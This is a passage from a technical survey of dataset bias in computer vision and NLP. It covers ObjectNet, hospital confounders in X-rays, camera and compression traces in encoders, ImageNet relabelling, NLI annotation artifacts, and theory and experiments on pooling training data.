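Their retraining experiment is better evidence that ObjectNet lacks the usual regularities. Earlier researchers had found that retraining an ImageNet model on just eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on eleven other datasets. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose only 10 points, to 39%. With 64 images per class, it reached 50%. A model can learn a dataset's regularities from a few examples, but ObjectNet's random poses and rooms leave few to learn. The randomisation was imperfect, because some objects are hard to stand on end and workers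 held some kinds more often than others.

Recent models have closed most of the gap. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large image encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding. In each case the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its ImageNet embeddings:

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% |
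| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 80.2% |

The gap is now about ten points for the best encoders. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced PEcore, also tested the model without training it on ImageNet labels, by matching each image to the class name with the closest embedding. PEcore got 88.2% on the 113 shared classes and 79.0% when it had to choose among all 313. The 88.2% isn't comparable with its 85.4% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

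Barbu and colleagues had expected diminishing returns from more data, and thought a change of architecture might bring the next big improvement. Unlike the 2018 networks, the best encoders are transformers, and they were trained on far larger image collections (5.4 billion image-text pairs for PEcore), so these results can't show whether architecture or data mattered more. Video may help too. After further training on 22 million videos with generated captions, PEcore gained about one point on ObjectNet and only 0.2 on ImageNet. The PEcore paper credits the well-matched captions, though a video also tends to show an object from more angles than a posed photograph does.

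### Hospitals and scanners

A medical image carries traces of where it was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from American hospital systems (*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, 2018). In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from another system than on new X-rays from the systems they were trained on.

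About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York were pneumonia cases, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the combined X-rays by source alone, with all of Mount Sinai's first, would place a random pneumonia case ahead of a random X-ray without pneumonia about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. A network trained on the combined X-rays scored 93% on this measure when tested on the same mixture, but 82% on X-rays from Indiana University.

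Mixing the collections made the source a strong clue to the disease. Adding a second hospital to make a dataset more varied can therefore introduce a new bias if the hospitals differ in both their equipment and their patients.

### Traces of the camera and the file

Some capture traces are invisible to people. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the embeddings of 47 encoders retain information about how an image was made. They processed ImageNet photographs with known settings, such as six levels of JPEG compression, and trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the embedding. For encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80% for compression, where chance is 17%, and for sharpening and resizing, where chance is 33%.

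To test the effect of the camera itself, they collected about 356,000 Flickr photographs that still had their camera data. They blacked out the central 95% of each picture to hide its content, since people use different cameras for different subjects. From the remaining border, all the CLIP-like encoders identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

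Ramos and colleagues also tested whether the trace in the embedding interferes with recognition. They gave each test image the label most common among its nearest neighbours in the training set. The accuracy of some encoders changed considerably when only the training images of the correct class shared the test image's compression, or when only those of the other classes did. It fell only slightly below normal when every training image had a different compression from the test image, or when the compression settings were random. Differences in compression did much less harm than a link between compression and class.

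A second test used real cameras. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once, in nearly all cases, with an older digital camera. They then tested whether each encoder, given one photograph as a query, could find the photograph of the same subject from the other type of camera. One encoder scored nearly perfectly when the wrong answers also came from the other type, but below 85% when they came from the same type as the query.

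Encoders that learn from images alone were the least affected, perhaps because they train on copies of each image that have been heavily altered, for instance by changing colours, blurring or converting to grey. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-like model with and without such alterations, and found that the alterations greatly reduced traces of image processing but had a smaller, less consistent effect on traces of the camera. Alterations can't be the whole explanation, because the SigLIP encoders retain less information about compression than other CLIP-like models, though they also train without strong alterations.

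In a follow-up, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the origin of the traces in the training data. They measured the link between class and compression with Cramér's V,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 / n}{\min(r, c) - 1}},$$

where n is the number of images, r and c are the numbers of classes and of compression settings, and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what independence would give. V is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when the link is as strong as possible. It was 0.047 for the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the full version with about 21,000. Models trained on the full version were also more sensitive to compression, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

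So they created the link artificially. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings at random, then recompressed each image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet50 on each version. As p rose, accuracy went up on test images compressed by the same rule, but at high p it fell clearly on the ordinary test images. This is a small-scale case of dataset bias, in which the home and outside datasets differ only in something people can hardly see. The networks trained at high p also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, so they seem to have learned to respond to fine pixel patterns in general.

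Web images also contain natural links between subject and camera settings. Among about 40 million LAION images that had kept their camera data, those with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land, and the aperture differed between weddings and eyewear. Stojnić and colleagues drew subsets with stronger and weaker links. The type of camera interfered more with the models trained on the stronger links, and those models were worse at recognition.

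The harm in ordinary ImageNet training seems modest, since artificial links as weak as the natural one did not noticeably reduce accuracy. It is also partly avoidable, as adding colour changes, blurring and grey conversion when training a ResNet50 raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%.

Replacing photographs with generated images does not remove the traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained models on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all saved with the same high-quality compression. These models were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as models trained on real photographs, which suggests that the generator had reproduced the traces in its training photographs.

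## Labels and negative examples: how annotation biases a dataset

The makers of a dataset must label the images they choose, and the labels depend on the annotators and their instructions as well as on the images. For each kind of object, the makers also need images that do not show it, because a model learns to recognize cars, for example, partly from the dataset's images without cars.

### Vague categories and single labels

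Different annotators may use different words for the same thing. Besides "grass" and "lawn", Torralba and Efros give the example of "painting" and "picture". Two datasets may also use the same name for different things. Torralba and Efros remark that if a dataset defines a car as a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will classify a family saloon seen from the side as a car.

Disagreements between annotators limit the score of even a perfect model. Suppose two groups of annotators label the same images and agree on 85% of them. A model that reproduced the first group's labels perfectly would score only 85% against the second group's.

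ImageNet shows how the annotators' task can cause errors even when they work carefully. Its workers were only checking a proposed label, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, and never had to choose among all the labels that might fit. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, describe what went wrong:

- A label can look plausible until one sees the alternatives. Workers accepted a feather boa as a "quill" and a school bus as a "passenger car".
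- Many photographs show several objects, but each has only one label. One image labelled "hammer" also shows a screwdriver and a power drill.
- Some classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

When several labels fit an image, the recorded one is usually the search query used to find it. A model that predicts the label of another object in the picture gets no credit.

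### What relabelling ImageNet found

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images. Because nobody can compare an image with 1,000 classes at once, they used 19 image models to propose labels. Five experts labelled 256 images as a reference. The researchers then searched subsets of the models and chose six whose proposals covered 97% of the experts' labels. Where all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept that label. For the other 24,889 images, five raters judged whether each proposed label was present, seeing up to eight labels at a time. A statistical model combined their answers, allowing for how often each rater erred.

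This gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the remaining 3,163 images because none of their labels passed. Under the new labels, called ReaL, a prediction is correct if it matches any of an image's labels. The original ImageNet labels scored 90.0% by this measure, and the two best models scored 90.5%. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 extra points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half.

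Beyer and colleagues suspected that newer models had learned to guess which of several correct labels ImageNet would have recorded. To test this, they calculated the score of an imaginary model that knows all the correct labels of an image and picks one at random. For class c, this is

$$a_c = \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{i \in I_c} \frac{1}{|L_i|},$$

where I_c is the set of images with the original label c and L_i is the set of correct labels for image i. For "desktop computer" the result is 29.9%, since most of these images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models scored 71.1%.

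This is good evidence that the models were not picking at random, but it doesn't prove that they were exploiting an accident of labelling, because a sensible rule such as "name the whole computer, not its parts" would also beat the random choice. The weaker gains on the new labels are better evidence that part of the progress was specific to ImageNet's labels.

Errors in the training labels also did harm. Training a ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the data instead of the usual 90 lowered its accuracy on the new labels from 82.5% to 81.6%. Beyer and colleagues then removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels a strong model disputed, and changed the training objective so that an image could have several labels. With both changes, longer training raised accuracy from 83.1% to 84.1%.

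The relabelling is also biased, since raters could only choose labels that a model had proposed. About half the images kept their original label without a new human check, so any mistake that all six models shared remained.

More recently, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) started the annotation from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups and had them draw a box around each object. Before labelling a class, the annotators looked through its images and wrote a definition, because the official one often did not fit. The class "tiger cat", for instance, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

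In one relabelling of ImageNet, annotators found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of all images (33.3%) had more than one correct label, compared with between 11% and 21.6% in four earlier relabellings. The rate was higher partly because of what the annotators chose to count. They at first marked every object they could find, then switched to those that stand out at a glance, because the labels had come to depend on how hard each person looked. Two careful teams can therefore label the same photograph differently without either being wrong.

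General-purpose models that can answer questions about images, such as GPT-5.4, gained 5 to 6 points when Volkov and colleagues scored them on the new labels. EVA-02, a leading network trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained only 0.05 points, from 91.33% to 91.38%. The reported accuracy figures imply that EVA-02 gave the rejected label on at least a third of the 4,150 images where the annotators had replaced it with another class. Some of these are natural mistakes, such as confusing two desert snakes that look almost identical. But EVA-02 could also have learned mistakes from its training labels, which came from the same procedure as the rejected ones.

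Volkov and colleagues also estimated label errors in test sets derived from ImageNet. Among images on which two very different models agreed, they counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label. This happened for 11.2% of such images in ImageNetV2 and 4.7% in the corrected ImageNet. The difference suggests that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. The estimate assumes that the two models share mistakes equally often on both sets. That assumption is doubtful for ObjectNet, whose creators deliberately photographed objects in unusual positions.

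### Clues that annotators leave in text

Annotators can also bias a dataset in which every label is correct. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). In SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, the premises are image captions, and paid crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

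Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly without the premises, whereas always choosing the most common label would get 34%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it got about 53%, against 35%.

To find the clues, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label,

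$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})},$$

which is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than independence would predict. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, since a sleeping person is doing none of the things a caption usually describes. "Tall", "sad" and "because" pointed to neutral, as workers added plausible details. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Length mattered too. Of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks, half were neutral.

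Some of these habits probably came from the SNLI instructions, which had one worked example, about two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors", the neutral one added that some puppies were running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch. Workers then wrote thousands of similar sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They warn against deleting the easy examples, because if all contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word becomes a clue to the other two labels.

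Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets and found that on several of them, hypothesis-only models clearly beat always guessing the most common label. But a clue in the data does not prove that a model given both sentences relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by rewriting 300 SNLI premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. They chose examples whose old label a simple model could predict, so a model that ignored the premise would have got most of them wrong. A model trained on ordinary SNLI got about 73% right, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

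The answer also varies between datasets. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) swapped each premise for a random one, which should make nearly every pair neutral. Twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their entailment and contradiction answers only 47% to 82% of the time, while models trained on RTE, an older dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. Adding such mismatched pairs to the MultiNLI training data raised one model's rate from 71.5% to 99.7% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because its captions are so alike that a random premise often still contradicted or entailed the hypothesis. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Srikanth and Rudinger.

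Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the clues stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Many of the words that gave away the label appeared in the instructions, which fits the idea that the SNLI example had influenced the human workers.

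Some dataset makers now run the check themselves. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that Google's Gemma 3 and a second model built on Gemma did worse than guessing when they saw only the hypothesis. This is reassuring only if the models had a chance to learn the patterns in the dataset, as the classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses did.

As models have become stronger, their success on half the input has also become harder to interpret. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave models the answer choices to school science questions without the questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 56% of the time, about twice as often as chance. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes guessed the missing question. These guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the answer was correct, compared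 with 9% when it was wrong. Working out the question from the choices takes knowledge that the test is meant to measure. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, therefore count a question as flawed only if models can answer it from the choices but cannot reconstruct the question from them. By this stricter standard, 21% of the questions in one of the twelve benchmarks they audited were flawed.

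### What counts as "not car"

Torralba and Efros thought the negative set received the least attention of the four causes of dataset bias. Every dataset contains only a small sample of all possible images without a car, for example. To find out whether such samples were representative, they trained a detector on each of their six datasets, using 100 boxes with the object and 1,000 without. They tested each detector on new positives from the dataset it was trained on, first with negatives from that dataset and then with negatives from all six combined. Both tests used 20,000 negatives, so the score expected by chance was the same.

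| Home dataset | Cars, home negatives | Cars, negatives from all six | People, home negatives | People, negatives from all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

The scores are average precision on a 0-to-100 scale. For SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, the scores fell by 15% to 22% of their original value, even though the cars and people still came from the home dataset. The detectors evidently mistook some things in the other datasets for cars, having never been trained to tell the two apart.

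A few confusing negatives can sharply lower average precision. Suppose a model ranks ten cars above all 20,000 negatives, for a perfect average precision of 100. If ten of the negatives are replaced by boxes that score higher than every car, average precision falls to 33. Some of the confusing boxes in LabelMe may have contained real cars, because its volunteers did not label every object in a scene.

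Torralba and Efros give different reasons why scores did not drop for ImageNet and Caltech-101. ImageNet's own negatives are so varied that those from the other datasets added nothing difficult, and its scores rose slightly. They think Caltech-101 is too easy. Its cars look so alike that a detector can pick them out from almost any background, but such a detector does very badly on cars from other datasets. They say the same of MSRC and count it among the datasets without a drop, although its scores fell by 6% to 7%.

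A negative set can also be insufficient in a way this test would not detect. Nearly all photographs of boats show water. If none of the negatives do, a model can score almost perfectly by detecting water, without learning to recognize boats. To prevent this, the negative set needs many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats. Combining six datasets helps only if at least one of them contains such pictures. Torralba and Efros knew of no easy way to test in general whether a negative set is sufficient.

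Torralba and Efros propose borrowing negative examples from other datasets. They credit a second remedy to Mark Everingham, an organiser of the PASCAL challenge: run standard recognisers over a huge unlabelled collection, keep the images they accept as showing the object, and remove by hand those that do show it. However, the resulting dataset is biased against the recognisers used to build it, which makes comparisons with newer methods unfair.

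### Cows and neural-network features

By 2015 many researchers had switched from hand-designed features to DeCAF features, which are taken from the inner layers of a neural network trained on ImageNet. Tommasi and colleagues tested whether the new features had solved the problem of dataset bias. In one test they trained cow classifiers on four datasets: PASCAL, SUN, MSRCORID (another Microsoft Research Cambridge collection) and ETH80 (objects photographed in a laboratory). They tested each classifier on cows from the other three, first with negatives from the same dataset as the cows, then with negatives from the dataset the classifier was trained on. The table shows average precision with features from the network's seventh layer, averaged over the three other datasets.

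| Trained on | Home test | Other datasets' cows and negatives | Other datasets' cows, home negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 46.6 | 40.9 | 38.1 |
| SUN | 40.1 | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| ETH80 | 90.1 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| MSRCORID | 97.7 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

If negative sets did not matter, the last two columns would be about equal. They were for PASCAL, but using test negatives from the classifier's own dataset raised the score by 11 points for SUN and by 36 for MSRCORID, nearly half of what the MSRCORID classifier had lost when tested on other datasets. With the older features, the ETH80 classifier gained most, rising from about 2 to 20, and the MSRCORID classifier gained nothing. The size of the effect depended on the features, but the neural-network features did not remove it.

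The experiment was small, covering one animal, the cow, with 18 test cows in each of ten runs. The higher scores also do not mean the classifiers recognised cows well. Each had learned to give low scores to images like its home negatives, so an unfamiliar image could rank above those negatives whether or not it showed a cow.

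## How training turns a dataset's regularities into errors elsewhere

A training algorithm searches for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on its training examples, so using any cue that predicts the label there lowers the error, whether or not the cue works in other datasets. A biased dataset can therefore cause errors elsewhere even when training works as intended.

### Two cues

A hypothetical classifier uses two cues to tell cars from motorbikes, in datasets with equal numbers of each vehicle. The object cue, say the shape of the outline, points to the right class 80% of the time in every dataset. The background cue points to the right class 90% of the time in dataset A but only 50% of the time in dataset B, which is no better than chance. The cues are independent given the class, so among the cars in one dataset, the outline is equally likely to be misleading whatever the background.

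Let x_o and x_b be the object cue and the background cue, each +1 if it points to "car" and −1 if it points to "motorbike". By Bayes' rule, the log-odds in dataset A are

$$\ln\frac{P_A(\text{car}\mid x_o, x_b)}{P_A(\text{motorbike}\mid x_o, x_b)} = x_o \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + x_b \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = x_o \ln 4 + x_b \ln 9 .$$

This is a weighted sum of features, like the score of a linear SVM. The background has the larger weight (ln 9 ≈ 2.20 versus ln 4 ≈ 1.39), so the best possible classifier for A follows the background whenever the cues disagree.

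| Cues that point to the right class | Share of images in A | Share of images in B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 40% |
| Object only | 8% | 40% |
| Background only | 18% | 10% |
| Neither | 2% | 10% |

A classifier that follows the background is 72 + 18 = 90% accurate on A and 40 + 10 = 50% accurate on B. One that follows the object is 80% accurate on both. A researcher who compares the two on fresh test images from A will prefer the one that is useless on B. Collecting more images from A will only confirm that choice.

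The classifier trained on A is also overconfident on B. When the cues agree, it gives the class they suggest odds of 36 to 1, or about 97%, but on B that class is correct only 80% of the time. When the cues disagree, it gives the class suggested by the background a 69% chance, but on B that class is correct only 20% of the time.

The damage depends on how hard the object is to recognise. If the object cue were right 95% of the time, its weight would be ln 19, or about 2.94, and the best classifier for A would decide by the object cue and score 95% on both datasets. Real images have many more than two features, but the background experiment that Ponce and colleagues report shows the same effect: performance dropped sharply when the backgrounds no longer matched the objects.

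### The same cues with pooled training

Now suppose that someone pools the two datasets, with a share π of the examples from A. The background cue is right in the pool with probability

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.5\,(1-\pi) = 0.5 + 0.4\,\pi ,$$

and the object cue is still right 80% of the time. The cues also remain independent given the class, because the object cue behaves identically in both datasets. The object cue is the better one when 0.5 + 0.4π < 0.8, which means π < 0.75.

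| Share of A in the pool | Background cue right in the pool | Cue that the best classifier follows | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | Background | 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 82% | Background | 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | Object | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | Object | 80% | 80% |

A team with 3,000 images from A would see no change until it had added more than 1,000 from B. Then its score on A would fall by 10 points and its score on B would rise by 30. If it tested only on A, it would conclude that the new images had done harm. Torralba and Efros warned that adding training data with different biases from the test data makes a classifier less effective. That is correct for the score on A, but a team does not always want to raise that score. The trade-off also matters when judging special methods for learning from several datasets, since pooled training is the simplest alternative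 to them.

The switch is abrupt here because each cue has only two values. With many graded cues, the change is more gradual. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports such a trade-off in two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on sets in which the share of examples with a misleading cue ranged from 0 to 100%. As that share rose, accuracy improved on images with misleading cues and declined on ordinary ones.

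Pooling works less well if the classifier can identify which dataset an image came from, for instance from traces left by the camera. The best pooled classifier then uses the background to classify images from A and the object to classify images from B, and scores 90% on A and 80% on B. Despite these high scores, it still relies on the background whenever an image resembles those in A. On a third dataset, taken with A's cameras but with uninformative backgrounds, it would be right half the time.

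### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. They call the training distribution and its labelling rule the source domain, S, and the new distribution and its labelling rule the target domain, T. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the two domains, and let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers on some set of features. Then, for every h in H,

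$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda .$$

(The version for finite samples adds a term for the uncertainty in measuring d, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The source error ε_S(h) is the error rate at home. The divergence d measures how different the images of the two domains look to the classifiers in H, without using any labels:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| \Pr_{x\sim S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)] \right| .$$

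For any two classifiers in H, one counts how often they disagree on images from S and how often on images from T. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates. Finally, λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the two domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)] .$$

It is large if no classifier in H suits both domains, for example because two groups of annotators label the same things differently.

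Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

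Tommasi and colleagues use these terms to explain why no single test captures dataset bias. The drop in score between datasets doesn't show how well the model did on its own dataset, and a test of whether a model can tell datasets apart mixes differences in the images with differences in the labels. They also found that richer features can make a classifier lose a larger share of its score on other datasets. With older features, a cow classifier trained on the SUN dataset scored 36 on SUN and lost 51% of that on other datasets. With features from the sixth layer of a neural network, it scored 63 on SUN but lost 67%. In terms of the bound, richer features can lower the source error and still raise the divergence, because they also record more of what is peculiar to each dataset.

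The bound guarantees little in the two-cue example. Let H contain the rules "follow the object" and "follow the background", along with their opposites, and let A be the source and B the target. The object and background rules disagree on 26% of the images in A and 50% of those in B, so half the divergence is 0.24. Following the object is the best single rule for both datasets, with an error of 0.2 on each, so λ is 0.4.

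| Rule | Error on A | Bound on the error on B | Actual error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Follow the object | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.84 | 0.20 |

The bound holds for both rules but is lower for the one that does worse on B. The divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so the bound is always lowest for the classifier with the lowest error on the training dataset, and a researcher cannot use it to decide which cue to trust.

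The bound is also only an upper limit. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it for a linear classifier that judged whether Amazon product reviews were positive or negative. For books and DVDs, the measured distance from the target product type, clothing, was by itself well above one half, so the bound gave no useful information about the true error. But the distance did correlate with the loss from training on one product type and testing on another.

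A small divergence doesn't ensure a small error either, because λ may be large. If two datasets contained identical images with opposite labels, the divergence would be zero, but a classifier that was perfect on one would be wrong on every image in the other. Estimating λ requires labelled target examples, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a classifier from another dataset. Many later methods nevertheless try to make the two sets of images look alike. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) warns that such methods often match misleading attributes, such as background or colour, instead of the features that determine the label.

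The same theory covers training on a weighted mixture of source and target examples to minimise error on the target. Let d_H be the complexity of H (its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, about the number of weights for a linear classifier), and let D be the total gap between the domains, which is half the divergence plus λ and a sampling term. With more than d_H/D² labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when the source data has zero weight, however much of it there is, because the harm from its difference from the target outweighs the benefit of more data. For values close to those of the review experiment, d_H = 1,601 and D = 0.715, this threshold is about 3,130 target examples.

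This result applies to a known target dataset. For an unseen one, we can only hope that a mixture of the available sources is closer to it than any single source is, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Mixing datasets from the web

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained versions of CLIP on image-text pairs from six sources: Flickr (the YFCC dataset), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two collections from the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million pairs. They tested the models on ImageNet and four related sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch.

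Accuracy depends on the amount of data and the length of training as well as the source, so to compare sources fairly, they plotted each model's accuracy on a related test set against its accuracy on ImageNet. After a standard transformation of the two scores, models trained on the same source fall close to one straight line, whatever their size or training time. Training on more data moves a model along its line. A source is more robust if its line lies nearer to equal accuracy on both test sets.

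No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock's line was highest on ImageNet-Sketch, and the Reddit images' line was highest on ObjectNet. Mixing sources did not combine these strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION fell on a line between the two sources' lines, and using all 30 million pairs gave practically the same line. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportions at a fixed total of 15 million, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

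They explain this with a simple model. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the features of an example from training source i be yθ_i plus random noise, where the vector θ_i is the direction that separates the classes in that source. A basic linear classifier trained on n₁ examples from the first source and n₂ from the second then learns, apart from noise, the average

$$\bar\theta = \frac{n_1\theta_1 + n_2\theta_2}{n_1+n_2} .$$

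The slope of the line depends on the angle between this average and the directions that separate the classes in the two test sets. Averaging gives a direction between θ₁ and θ₂, and the slope also lies between those of the two sources. The model is much simpler than CLIP, but it predicts that mixing the training data has the same effect as averaging the outputs of separately trained linear classifiers. When the researchers tested this by averaging the outputs of a CLIP model trained on YFCC and one trained on LAION, the results fell on the line for the mixture. A team can therefore estimate how a new source would affect its model's robustness without training on the combined data.

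The experiments used far fewer than the 400 million pairs that OpenAI's CLIP was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the lines hold at larger scales, citing models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer that fell on the same line as OpenAI's. Their result also concerns robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy, so a larger mixture may still be more accurate on every test set than a smaller set of better data.

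### Adding a second hospital

Training on a mix of two datasets can produce a worse model than training on either one alone if the datasets differ in how common each label is. Zech and colleagues had already shown that networks trained on X-rays can use the hospital as a clue to a disease. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often this effect outweighs the benefit of extra data.

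They used four public collections of chest X-rays with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, three from the United States (MIMIC, CheXpert and NIH) and one from Spain (PadChest). For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia and edema, they trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second hospital. They tested both networks on both hospitals. This setup favoured adding data, since the added images came from one of the hospitals used for testing.

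They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any of four groups. The groups are the patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 cases (43%). When they cut the combined set to the size of the single-hospital one, adding the second hospital lowered the score in 51% of cases. Some of the benefit in the other cases had evidently come from having more images.

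The proposed cause is the link between hospital and disease. In CheXpert, 26% of images are labelled as showing edema, compared with 1.2% in PadChest, so the odds of edema are 28 times as high for a CheXpert image. In the example with cars and motorbikes, the object cue changes the odds by a factor of 16 (from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1) and A's background cue by a factor of 81. The hospital is therefore a strong clue, and it is also easy to detect. A network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images using only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an X-ray.

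A network that uses this shortcut should improve on the groups the shortcut gets right, such as sick patients at the hospital with more disease, and get worse on the others, such as sick patients at the hospital with less. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases where the score fell. The scores may also have fallen because adding images from a hospital with little disease makes the disease rarer in the training set, which could lead a network to predict "healthy" more often everywhere without recognising any hospital. That effect alone would lower accuracy on sick patients at both hospitals, which fits the results less well, but Compton and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

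Extra data nearly always helped the networks detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often hurt their detection of pneumonia, even though the frequency of both diseases differs greatly between the hospitals. Pneumonia was harder to detect, so the hospital clue may have been more useful for it, as the two-cue example would suggest.

An obvious remedy is to balance the pool by discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease is equally common in both. In 45 of the 47 cases where adding data had hurt, the balanced pool did better than the unbalanced one, but it also beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of them. In the 61 cases where adding data had helped, balancing made results worse 26 times, probably because it discarded images. Balancing removes only the overall link between hospital and disease. The two can still be related among images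 that look alike, for instance if the same faint shadow is usually a sign of disease at one hospital and of an older machine at the other.

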